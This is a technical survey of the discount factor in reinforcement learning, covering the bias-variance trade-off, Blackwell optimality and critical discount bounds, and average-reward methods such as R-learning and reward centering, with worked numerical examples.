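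*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the argument to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. These agents need a lower γ when the dataset is small or covers the relevant situations poorly. The paper also proves that lowering γ is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model. The mortality reading of the discount gives some intuition for this, since planning at γ = 0.9 gives the same scores as planning at 0.99 with an added 1-in-11 chance at each step that all reward ends. A planner that assumes this risk avoids plans that depend on many uncertain steps going well.

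### Partial information and learned models

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies agents that can't see the full state. It builds on *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, an earlier analysis of how much an agent loses by planning with a short horizon when its model is accurate. One measure of this loss is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If the choice doesn't change them, as with the two equally good corridors, the agent loses nothing by planning at γ = 0.

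Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As γ increased, the agent's best policy tended to stop changing at a lower value when the agent could see less. When all the states looked the same, the agent could do no better than maximize immediate reward. In a pole-balancing task, the longest horizon did best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better when the sensors were slightly noisy. With very noisy sensors, no value of γ worked.

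*HaM-World* (2026) tested a learned model on four control tasks, holding γ fixed and changing only how many steps ahead the planner looked. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the original setting of six. The planner made a new plan after every real observation, so it never needed accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

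Language models also make more errors over longer plans. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model tested was less accurate when predicting its next three actions than when predicting only one. But a longer plan does no harm when forecasts are perfect. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes this case for a battery operator, whose profit rises with the planning horizon and then levels off.

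### Noise in policy gradients

Many learning systems have no explicit model of the environment. A policy-gradient method, for example, adjusts the parameters of a policy directly, making an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. But later rewards also depend on chance and on all the actions taken since, which adds noise. A discount reduces this noise by giving later rewards less weight.

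Lowering the discount factor γ reduces the variance of estimates of an action's value but adds bias, an error that averaging over more data doesn't remove. If the noise in each reward is independent and has variance 1, the discounted sum of rewards has variance 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1−γ²). This is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 5.3 at γ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. But if an action's only benefit is a point that arrives 50 steps later, that benefit counts for 0.61 points at γ = 0.99 and only 0.005 at γ = 0.9.

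Dewanto and Gallagher cite theorems by Baxter and Bartlett (2001) and Kakade (2001) for this trade-off, and they also give an exact expression for the bias. The gradient of average reward is the sum of two terms. The first uses discounted values, and a program can estimate it from experience. The second is

(1−γ) × Σ p(s) × v(s) × ∇ln p(s)

where p(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, v(s) is its discounted value, and ∇ is the change per unit change in the policy's parameters. Programs usually leave this term out because it's hard to calculate how p(s) changes. As γ approaches 1, it disappears if the system always settles into the same set of states, because (1−γ)v(s) then approaches the same number everywhere and changes in probabilities that sum to 1 must cancel.

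The bias that a lower discount factor γ introduces into average reward also depends on mixing, which is how quickly the influence of the system's starting state fades. Amit and colleagues report that Kakade showed this bias is smaller when mixing is faster.

A bound with this property takes only a few steps to derive. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the best achievable average reward. Suppose that under the policy achieving it, the expected reward t steps from any starting state is within mᵗ of g, for some m below 1. The discounted score of that policy is then at least g/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γm) from every state, and the policy that is optimal under γ must score at least as much. Any policy's average reward equals 1−γ times its discounted score, averaged over the states in proportion to how often the policy visits them. The discounted policy's average reward is therefore at least

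g − (1−γ)/(1−γm)

At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 0.02 points a step if m = 0.5 and 0.5 points a step if m = 0.99. Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ improved value estimates more when mixing was slow, because a short record then represents the environment poorly. So lowering γ may introduce the most bias in the same environments where it removes the most noise.

Generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique for policy gradients, uses γ in this way. It estimates how much better an action was than the policy's usual choice by starting with the one-step surprise

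δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then adding later surprises with decreasing weights: δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …. At λ = 0 only the first surprise counts, and at λ = 1 the sum equals the discounted rewards actually received minus V(sₜ). Both settings reduce variance, but they cause different biases. If V is exactly right for the chosen γ, lowering λ adds no bias, whereas a γ below 1 still underweights delayed effects. The designer's goal can remain the undiscounted total throughout, with γ serving only to make the estimate less noisy.

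### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

An agent that has no discount can also behave as if it had one. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Gabaix and Laibson consider an agent that cares equally about all times but has to estimate what future events will be worth. Its forecasts are right on average but noisy, so it combines each one with a prior expectation. Forecasts of more distant events are noisier, so the agent relies more on the prior for them.

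If the prior and the noise both follow normal distributions, the standard rule for combining them gives the formula. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance P, and let the noise in a forecast t years ahead have variance Nt. The rule weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the weight on the forecast is

D(t) = (1/Nt) / (1/Nt + 1/P) = P/(P + Nt) = 1/(1 + at), where a = N/P

Since the noise averages out to zero, the agent's average estimate of an event truly worth u is D(t) × u. The agent therefore acts, on average, as if it multiplied future value by 1/(1+at), even though it's perfectly patient.

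For example, let P = 100 and N = 25, so a = 0.25. If better forecasting cuts N to 4, a falls to 0.04. For an event truly worth 20 points, the average estimates are as follows.

| Years ahead | Estimate when a = 0.25 | Estimate when a = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

With perfect forecasts, a would be zero and every estimate would be 20. Gabaix and Laibson therefore predict that people discount less when they are more skilled at forecasting, have more experience with the subject, or have more time to think.

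No constant γ produces this pattern. With a = 0.25, the weight falls by 17% between the first and second years but by only 4% between the twentieth and twenty-first. The agent's preferences can therefore reverse as events approach. It values 10 points in 11 years at 2.7 on average and 15 points in 15 years at 3.2, so it prefers the larger reward. Ten years later the estimates are 8.0 and 6.7, so it prefers the smaller reward. But Gabaix and Laibson find that the agent does not want to commit itself in advance, because its problem is poor foresight rather than a lack of self-control.

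The agent's estimates shrink towards the prior mean, which need not be zero. If the agent expects a typical event to be worth 10 points, then at four years with a = 0.25 it estimates, on average, that an event truly worth 20 is worth 15 and that an event truly worth 0 is worth 5. A discount can't raise an estimate from 0 to 5, so it approximates this reasoning well only when the prior mean is close to zero.

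An agent that already reasons this way does not need an added γ, which would correct for the same uncertainty twice. The planners that Jiang and colleagues tested treat their estimated model as exact, so for them a lower γ is a rough substitute for accounting for that uncertainty.

### A correction that should shrink

If a discount is a correction for error, it should weaken as the error shrinks, but a fixed γ doesn't. Suppose the robot's west corridor leads to a full storeroom 70% of the time and its east corridor 50%, so west is better by a point. After the robot has tried each corridor 10,000 times, its estimates of these chances are almost exact. At γ = 0.05 it still goes east every time, so the discount that once protected it from noise now only reduces its reward.

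A designer can choose γ again as the data grows. Jiang and colleagues tested this with cross-validation, which builds a model from part of the data and scores each candidate policy on a model built from the rest. No fixed γ did best at every amount of data, but the γ chosen by cross-validation came close to the best at each. They warn that a small validation set can make shortsighted policies look better than they are, because a model built from few samples leaves out much of the real randomness. The scoring must also use the goal's own discount factor, or none if the goal has none.

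Designers can also raise γ on a schedule during training. Amit and colleagues trace this practice to work from 1997 and note that OpenAI used something similar in its 2018 system for playing a video game. But it can be hard to judge when a model is good enough for a longer horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task and found that the version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so accuracy may not explain the difference in planning. Still, the result suggests designers should test long-range planning directly before they lengthen the horizon.

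A designer can also reduce overfitting without changing γ. In their small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that penalizing large learned parameters improved results about as much as lowering γ. With the simulated robots, the penalty helped more than a lower γ in some cases and less in others. The advantage of a short horizon therefore depends partly on which other corrections the designer has tried. When a penalty works as well, the designer can keep the long horizon.

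## The case that a discount close to one does no harm

In the three-path problem, value iteration chose the wrong path at γ = 0.9 however long it ran. At γ = 0.95, or any other value above 10/11, it chooses the six-step path that the designer wants. Setting γ to 0.95 therefore keeps the scores finite and lets the calculation converge, while still selecting the path with the highest undiscounted score.

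Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that stays optimal for every discount factor γ from some threshold below 1 up to 1. Researchers call this a Blackwell-optimal policy, and the threshold the critical discount factor. Such a policy also earns the highest possible average reward per step, so a designer who cares about the long run can keep the discount as long as γ is close enough to 1. Critics accept the theorem but doubt that designers can tell how close is close enough, or carry out the computation that such a γ requires.

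### Why the best policy stops changing

Any two of the three paths have equal scores at only one value of γ between 0 and 1. The highest of these values is 10/11, so the ranking of the paths stays the same for all γ between 10/11 and 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that this happens in every finite problem. Solving the linear equations for a policy's discounted scores gives a ratio of two polynomials in γ for each state, and the difference between two policies' scores is also such a ratio. Such a ratio is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points, so two policies whose scores differ at all have equal scores at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem also has finitely many policies if each policy fixes one action per state. There is therefore a largest γ below 1 at which any two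 policies' scores cross, and a policy that is optimal just above it stays optimal as γ rises to 1.

The theorem covers only finite problems. With infinitely many policies, the crossings can get arbitrarily close to 1, so a critical value may not exist.

### Average reward, bias and a remainder

A policy's discounted score from state s has three parts:

v(s) = g/(1−γ) + b(s) + e(s)

Here g is the policy's average reward per step. The bias, b(s), is the expected sum of the differences between its rewards and g when it starts in state s. The remainder, e(s), approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

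The two-state problem shows all three. The best policy and the lazy one both end up earning one point per step, so g is 1 for each. On average, the lazy policy spends 10 steps in state A earning nothing, so its bias is −10, while the best policy spends 1.25 steps there, so its bias is −1.25. The lazy policy's score from A breaks down as follows.

| γ | g/(1−γ) | Bias | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
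| 0.9 | 10 | −10 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −10 | 0.83 | 90.83 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −10 | 0.09 | 990.09 |

A Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest average reward because of the first part. If one policy earns d more per step than another, its first part is larger by d/(1−γ). This difference grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the difference in bias stays fixed. When two policies have the same average reward, discounting with γ close enough to 1 favors the one with the higher bias, so it can distinguish the best policy from the lazy one when average reward alone cannot.

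Even the bias can leave a tie. Suppose a system can take two points immediately, or one point now and another on the next step, after which all reward stops. Both choices have an average of zero and a bias of 2. Veinott (1969) dealt with such ties through a ladder of stricter and stricter criteria. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

lim (as γ → 1) of (1−γ)^(−n) × [ v(π*) − v(π) ] ≥ 0

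The formula compares average reward at n = −1 and bias at n = 0. In the example, the two choices score 2 and 1+γ, a difference of 1−γ. At n = 0, that difference goes to zero as γ approaches one, so both choices pass. At n = 1, the formula divides the difference by 1−γ, which leaves 1, so only the choice that gives two points immediately passes.

A policy that passes one rung of the ladder also passes every rung below it. Dewanto and Gallagher report Veinott's result that, with |S| states, a policy that passes at n = |S| is Blackwell-optimal. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer rungs are enough. For problems with whole-number rewards, the number needed grows roughly as √(|S|(1 + log W)), where W is the largest reward. A designer who values equal rewards equally, whenever they arrive, may not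 need the upper rungs. In the example, the n = 1 rung only ranks two ways of collecting the same two points.

### How close to 1 is close enough

The critical value depends mainly on how long the better choice takes to produce its reward. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an endless task with a single decision. Going left gives one point immediately, and going right gives two points "after five time steps". The paper gives no critical value, and the result depends on how the steps are counted. If the single point arrives on the first step and the two points on the fifth, the delay between them is four steps. Going right is then better when 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ is above about 0.84, provided both routes take equally long to return to the start. If the two points came five full steps after the single one, the critical value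 would be about 0.87.

With a delay of k steps, the threshold is 2^(−1/k).

| Delay in steps | Critical γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,443 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 1.44 million |

For the system to wait for the two points when the delay is long, its effective horizon has to be at least about 1.44 times the delay. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the system waits only if the delay is 68 steps or less.

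The threshold for γ also depends on the size of the rewards. If going right gave 1.01 points instead of 2, a delay of only four steps would need a γ of 0.9975, or an effective horizon of about 400 steps. But a designer who set γ below that threshold would lose only about 1% of the achievable reward, compared with half under the original rewards.

The threshold also rises if the quicker choice lets the system start again sooner. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes a robot that can either serve a printer, for an average of one point a step, or deliver mail, for an average of two. The printer loop takes five steps and gives 5 points at the end, while the mail loop takes ten steps and gives 20. If the robot chose only once, mail would be better for γ above 0.76. But a robot that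 chooses the printer can complete the loop twice in the same ten steps, which raises the threshold to 0.80.

### Choices that switch back

A designer might raise γ until the policy stops changing and conclude that γ has passed the critical value. This can fail because the policy may change again as γ increases further.

In a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), the left branch of a fork gives 10 points immediately. The right branch gives nothing, then 50 points, then takes 50 points away, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor. This equals 10 at γ ≈ 0.28 and γ ≈ 0.72, and the right branch is better only when γ is between those values.

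| γ | Left | Right | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |

At γ = 0.5, the gain counts for 25 points and the loss that follows it for only 12.5. At γ = 0.2 the gain is discounted too heavily to change the choice, and at γ = 0.8 the loss counts for almost as much as the gain. A designer who tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would get the same choice each time and might conclude that it was settled. Without a discount, taking the gain and then the loss earns nothing, while the other choice earns 10.

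Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any even number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Their construction compares one point now with a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, which is worth r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, a polynomial in γ. With enough rewards to adjust, they can make that polynomial cross 1 wherever they like. One of their examples has six states, and its best action changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They could equally have put the last change at 0.9999. Such rewards may be rare in practice, but the proof means that no finite set of trials at lower values can show that γ is high enough.

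Grand-Clément and Petrik also separate two thresholds that earlier authors had often treated as one. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². From γ = 0.5 upwards, no action beats the first. But at γ = 0.75 the third is also worth 1, so a planner could return it, although it is worth only 0.89 without a discount. Above 0.75, every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal. They call this higher threshold the Blackwell discount factor.

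The gap between the two thresholds matters less than it may seem. Two policies with different scores can tie only at isolated values of γ, so a designer would have to choose one of those values exactly to get a tie. Near-ties are a greater risk for a planner that works with approximate values, since it can easily choose the wrong action. At γ = 0.74, the values of the first and third actions differ by less than 0.0002.

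### Bounds on the critical value

If a designer could calculate a number that the critical value never exceeds, choosing γ would be simple. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one for any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are all fractions with a common denominator m. Setting two policies' scores equal gives a polynomial equation in γ, which they can write with whole-number coefficients. They show that γ = 1 always solves it. Any crossing below 1 is another solution, and a result from number theory says how close together two different solutions can be. The crossing must therefore lie at least that far below 1. They conclude that the Blackwell discount factor is less than

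1 − 1 / ( 2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N )

where N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| × r × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards.

This formula is far too cautious to use directly. In the two-state problem, with every probability in tenths, N is 3 and L is 6.4 million, so the formula requires a γ within 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round such a γ to 1. Yet the true critical value is zero, because moving from A to B is the best action for any positive γ.

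The bound still has theoretical value. The number of digits needed to write γ grows only about as the square of the number of states, so linear programming can solve the discounted problem in polynomial time. The older polynomial-time method for finding a Blackwell-optimal policy solves 3(|S|+1) linear programs one after another, and Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of it.

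Later papers have tightened these bounds and extended them to games in which two players take turns. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the bound for Blackwell optimality and gave the first bounds for the criteria in Veinott's hierarchy that are stricter than average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues tightened the bounds further by comparing only pairs of policies that differ in a single state.

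Some problems need an extreme γ, so better proofs can't remove the difficulty entirely. Allamigeon and colleagues report earlier results in which the effective horizon at the critical value grows on the order of 2^(|S|/3), or about a thousand steps for 30 states and a billion for 90. These examples involve chance. If every action has only one possible outcome and the designer wants only the best average reward, a bound from Zwick and Paterson (1996) limits the necessary horizon to 8W|S|³ steps, which is 80 million for 100 states and rewards of up to 10. This worst-case bound grows far more slowly with the number of states than 2^(|S|/3) does.

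All these bounds depend on the rewards and probabilities as well as the number of states, because the number of states alone is not enough to give a bound. In the two-choice problem, reducing the delayed reward from 2 towards 1 moves the critical value arbitrarily close to 1 without adding a state.

### Solving average-reward problems with a discount

A designer who will accept a small loss doesn't need to reach the critical value. Let H be the span of the best policy's bias, the difference between its highest and lowest bias over all starting states. In the two-state problem, H is 1.25. If the best average reward, g, is the same from every state, the policy that achieves it has a discounted score of at least g/(1−γ) − H wherever it starts.

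Now suppose a planner finds a policy whose discounted score is within δ of the best possible in every state. Multiplying that score by 1−γ and averaging over the states that the policy visits, as in the previous section, gives an average reward of at least

g − (1−γ)(H + δ)

To lose no more than ε per step, the designer can choose 1−γ = ε/(2H) and solve the discounted problem to within δ = H. In the two-state problem, ε = 0.01 gives γ = 0.996.

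Jin and Sidford (2021) proved a reduction of this kind. As Dewanto and Gallagher describe it, a policy comes within ε of the best average reward if it solves a discounted problem to within ε/(3(1−γ)), with γ chosen based on ε and a property of the MDP. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, the result relies on assumptions about mixing times.

The reduction also shows how much data a learner needs. Suppose it has a simulator that it can query for any of S states and A actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed to solve the hardest discounted problems to within δ is

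SA / ( (1−γ)³ δ² )

Replacing δ with ε/(1−γ) turns this sample count into SA/((1−γ)ε²). Because 1−γ has to shrink in proportion to ε, the count grows as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples.

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) improved the rate for the discounted problem to SA × H/((1−γ)²δ²). With the same substitution, 1−γ cancels out, leaving SA × H/ε². Halving the error then takes only four times as many samples, and bringing γ closer to 1 does not increase the total. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) had already used a similar reduction, which required γ to be at least 1 − 1/H, meaning an effective horizon of at least H steps.

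The rate SA × H/ε² holds for weakly communicating MDPs, in which the system can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. For problems that don't meet this condition, such as a warehouse with one-way doors into two separate halls, Zurek and Chen's discounted rate has B + H in place of H, where B reflects how long the system can spend in states it will never return to.

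These results are the best support for treating the discount as harmless, because they show that γ can approach 1 without a huge increase in the data required. However, the designer needs a simulator that can start from any state and an estimate of H to choose γ.

A small loss per step can also be a large share of the reward when rewards are rare. Suppose the two-choice problem has a delay of 1,000 steps, and each route takes 1,001 steps to return to the start. Going right earns about 0.002 points per step, and going left earns about 0.001. At γ = 0.99 the system goes left and loses about 0.001 points per step. That is well within an ε of 0.01, but it is half of what the system could have earned. To guarantee 99% of the best average, ε would have to be about 0.00002, which makes 1/ε² about 2.5 billion.

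### Choosing γ without knowing the problem

Naik and colleagues object that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learning system doesn't know in advance. (This is separate from their main argument, that discounting defines no proper objective for large continuing tasks.) Dewanto and Gallagher found that the critical value changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among problems of the same type. A value that worked on a small version of a task might therefore fail on a larger one.

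Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the objection precise with what he calls distracting long-horizon problems. In these problems, the system can stay where it is and collect a small reward at every step, or travel to a distant state and collect a large one at every step from then on. If the journey takes D steps, travelling is better when γ^D exceeds the small reward divided by the large one. A designer who knows both rewards and the distance can therefore calculate a safe γ. With rewards of 1 and 10 and a journey of 500 steps, γ must be above about 0.9954.

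Denis proves that knowing only two of the three quantities is not enough. Any γ the designer picks will fail on some problem that fits the two known quantities. For example, a designer who knows that the rewards are 1 and 10 might choose γ = 0.99, but then the system will never set out if the journey takes 230 steps or more.

This rules out a single value of γ that is safe for every problem, but it doesn't show that designers usually lack the facts they need to choose one. A warehouse operator may well know that no trip takes more than 500 steps, and a generous upper limit on the distance is enough. Denis himself suggests that a system might first learn the distance and the rewards, then use them to set γ.

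### Slow learning and small differences

Even a designer who knows the critical value may have trouble using it. Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, a method with a proof that its policy will probably be within a chosen tolerance of the discounted optimum. He ran it on a small distracting problem, five times at each of two settings. With γ set less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the critical value of about 0.847 and a tolerance of 0.05, every run took about 26 billion samples and ended with a policy that didn't even maximize average reward. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, every run found the Blackwell-optimal policy after about 100 billion samples.

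The failures occurred because the two policies have almost the same discounted score just above the critical value. Denis measured a gap of about 0.0005, a hundredth of the tolerance, so the wrong policy satisfied the guarantee. In the successful runs the gap was about 0.0025, still far below the tolerance, so the guarantee didn't ensure success there either. The experiment covers one small problem and changes two settings at once, but it shows that the theorem applies to exact solutions, and that a nearly optimal policy for a good γ can still be a bad policy for the long run.

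Moving γ well above the critical value widens such gaps but slows learning. Dewanto and Gallagher trained a standard learning method on a small grid-navigation task with a critical value of about 0.83. Lower values led to worse policies. Values near the critical value gave the best average reward or close to it, and higher values took longer to reach that level. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the data needed by some learning methods grows as 1/(1−γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires a thousand times as many samples.

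Naik and colleagues' claim that discounted methods are "unusable" when γ is close to 1 is too strong in general. Zurek and Chen's rate for average reward doesn't depend on γ, and Dewanto and Gallagher mention a 2020 variant of Q-learning whose data requirements don't depend on it either, though only for a particular type of environment. Both exceptions come with conditions, so a designer using an ordinary learning method should still expect it to slow down when γ is close to 1.

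A discount close to one also causes a numerical problem. The average reward, g, adds g/(1−γ) to every score, which can hide the differences between actions. Schneckenreither gives an example with two loops that both average one point a step. One gives 2 points and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. For a system that normally takes the first loop, the two actions are worth 100.502 and 100.482 at γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.02%. At γ = 0.9999, the difference is 0.0002 out of about 10,000. Many neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which are spaced about 0.001 apart at that size and so can't represent the difference.

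Taking the second loop once does not reduce the total undiscounted reward, so this mistake is harmless. But the same loss of precision can affect decisions that do matter, and a system that estimates its scores from experience will usually make errors much larger than rounding errors. To fix this, Schneckenreither estimates the average reward separately and subtracts its contribution. At γ = 0.99 this removes 100 from both scores, leaving 0.502 and 0.482, which differ by about 4%.

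## The case for dropping the discount

Naik and colleagues' main objection to discounting, raised in 2019, is that in an endless task it usually gives a large learning system no proper goal, because it provides no single number for ranking policies. Moving γ closer to 1 does not answer this objection. They propose maximizing average reward per step instead.

### Policies that the discount cannot rank

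Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted score from any state. This definition compares policies state by state, so it gives only a partial order. If one policy is better from some states and worse from others, neither ranks above the other.

If the system can store a separate action for every state, discounting still leaves at least one policy that is best from every state at once, as Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959. But large systems rely on function approximation, typically a neural network with too few parameters to express every possible policy. The network usually can't express a policy that is best from every state, so the system has to find the best policy among those it can express.

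Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, X and Y, that its sensors can't tell apart, and presses one of two buttons at each step. The left button earns 10 points in X and nothing in Y. The right button earns 9.5 points in Y and nothing in X. The ideal policy presses left in X and right in Y, but the robot must follow the same rule in both rooms. At γ = 0.9, its options score as follows.

| Rule | Score from X | Score from Y | Average per step |
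|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Always right | 45.0 | 50.0 | 4.75 |

Neither rule is better from both rooms. Pressing buttons at random doesn't produce a rule that is, because pressing left more often raises the score from X and lowers the score from Y. Under average reward, each rule has a single score, and "always left" has the highest.

A designer could get a full ranking from the discounted scores by deciding how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues consider several ways to do this. Counting only the starting state gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task. A robot that starts in Y would always press right and earn 4.75 points a step instead of 5 forever, because of the room it was in for one step. Any other fixed weighting requires extra information from the designer and changes the problem. The remaining options are to let γ approach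 1 or to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there, and both are equivalent to using average reward.

The title *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* is true of the usual definition but too broad as a claim about every discounted objective, because a designer who scores policies from the starting state does have an optimization problem. However, that problem doesn't describe very well what most designers want from an endless task.

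### An identity in which γ drops out

The last of those options takes only a few lines to work out. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s, and r(s) its expected reward there. Its average reward, g, is then the sum of d(s) × r(s). Its discounted score from s is the reward now plus the discounted score from the next state:

v(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ p(s′|s) × v(s′)

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states. Call the total on the left J, the policy's discounted score averaged over the states it visits. This gives

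J = g + γ × Σ over s′ of [ Σ over s of d(s) × p(s′|s) ] × v(s′)

The bracket is how often the policy arrives in s′, which in the long run equals the share of time it spends there, d(s′). The sum is therefore J again, so J = g + γJ, and

J = g/(1−γ)

The robot spends half its time in each room, so J is 50 for "always left" and 47.5 for "always right", ten times their average rewards. Changing γ multiplies both by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. When the starting state follows these long-run shares, the expected reward is g at every later step, so the way the designer weights the steps doesn't affect the ranking. Naik and colleagues note that any weights with a finite sum would give the same ranking, as long as they are the same in every state.

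If J is the goal, γ doesn't affect which policy is best. It becomes a setting of the algorithm, like a learning rate.

### Why greedy learning still depends on γ

Ordinary discounted methods can fail to maximize average reward, depending on γ. Q-learning, one of the most common, estimates the discounted score of each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. This improves v(s) one state at a time, without accounting for how the choice changes the time the system spends in each state. As Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, the weights d(s) depend on the policy, so the policy with the best score in every state need not have the best average score.

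The two-choice problem from the previous section shows the difference. Going left gives one point on the first step, and going right gives two on the fifth. Suppose both routes return to the start after five steps. At γ = 0.8, the discounted scores along each route are as follows.

| Position on the route | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the choice) | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
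| 4 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Q-learning compares only the first row, so it goes left and earns half of what it could. The identity concerns the last row, where going right scores twice as much as going left, matching the ratio of their average rewards. Naik and colleagues accept that an algorithm could estimate discounted scores and then maximize their average directly. γ would be a tuning parameter for that algorithm, but Q-learning doesn't maximize that average.

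### Learning from rewards above the average

Schwartz's 1993 method, R-learning, removes γ from the calculation altogether. The program keeps a running estimate, ḡ, of the average reward, along with a value R(s,a) for each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it moves R(s,a) part of the way towards

r − ḡ + max over a′ of R(s′,a′)

This is the Q-learning update with γ = 1 and the average subtracted from the reward. Under a fixed policy, rewards above and below the average offset each other in the long run, so the values can settle without a discount. If a was the highest-valued action, the program also moves ḡ towards r + max R(s′,a′) − R(s,a).

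Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A system goes round three states, A, B and C, and earns 3 points on leaving A and nothing otherwise, so its average is 1. The values 1, −1 and 0 satisfy the equations:

- A: 3 − 1 + (−1) = 1
- B: 0 − 1 + 0 = −1
- C: 0 − 1 + 1 = 0

These values are the biases from the previous section.

An alternative method, RVI Q-learning, subtracts the value of a fixed reference state instead of ḡ. Xu and colleagues compared neural-network versions of RVI Q-learning and R-learning on a simulated network with 8 sensors and 24 users, where the program had to balance fresh data against battery use. Over 30 runs, the RVI version's results varied widely with the choice of reference state. The program may never visit that state in training, so the neural network's estimate of its value can be badly wrong. The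 R-learning version was much more stable, though they had to adapt it. It also updated ḡ after exploratory actions, to avoid wasting data, and took its targets from a slowly changing copy of the neural network.

Average reward also leaves ties, such as the one between Schneckenreither's two loops that each average one point a step. His program breaks ties by subtracting the average and then learning values at two discount factors. At 0.999, the two actions are worth 0.493 and 0.492, which the program treats as equal, so it compares their values at 0.8, which are 0.555 and 0.145. Because the lower discount factor only decides between actions that tie at the higher one, it can't sacrifice long-run reward unless the program wrongly treats two actions as equal.

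### Centering the rewards of a discounted learner

Designers can also keep γ and subtract the average reward from each reward, which Naik and colleagues (2024) call reward centering. Like Schneckenreither's adjustment, this removes the term g/(1−γ) that every state's value shares. In the three-state loop, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the ordinary value of A from 11.07 to 101.01, but the centered value from 1.07 to 1.01.

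They tested this on a queuing problem in which a program accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers. An accepted job earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on its priority, and a rejected job earns nothing but leaves a server free. After training, typical values were as follows.

| γ | Q-learning | Q-learning with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

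The first two rows imply an average of about 2.7 points a step, which would put the value at γ = 0.999 near 2,700. Ordinary Q-learning had apparently reached only about half that value when training ended. Its performance got worse at high γ. Performance with centering did not, and over a wide range of settings it kept improving all the way to γ = 1.

The method depends on a good estimate of the average reward. The simplest estimate is the mean of the rewards so far, but that reflects the policy that collected the data, which may not be the policy under study. In one test, the policy under study earned 0.25 points a step, but the estimate settled near 0.5 because the data came from a policy that earned about that much. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 the error of about 0.25 in this test produces a shift of about 25 points. Naik and colleagues got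 much closer to the true average by updating the estimate, ḡ, from the same error that corrects the values, r − ḡ + γV(s′) − V(s).

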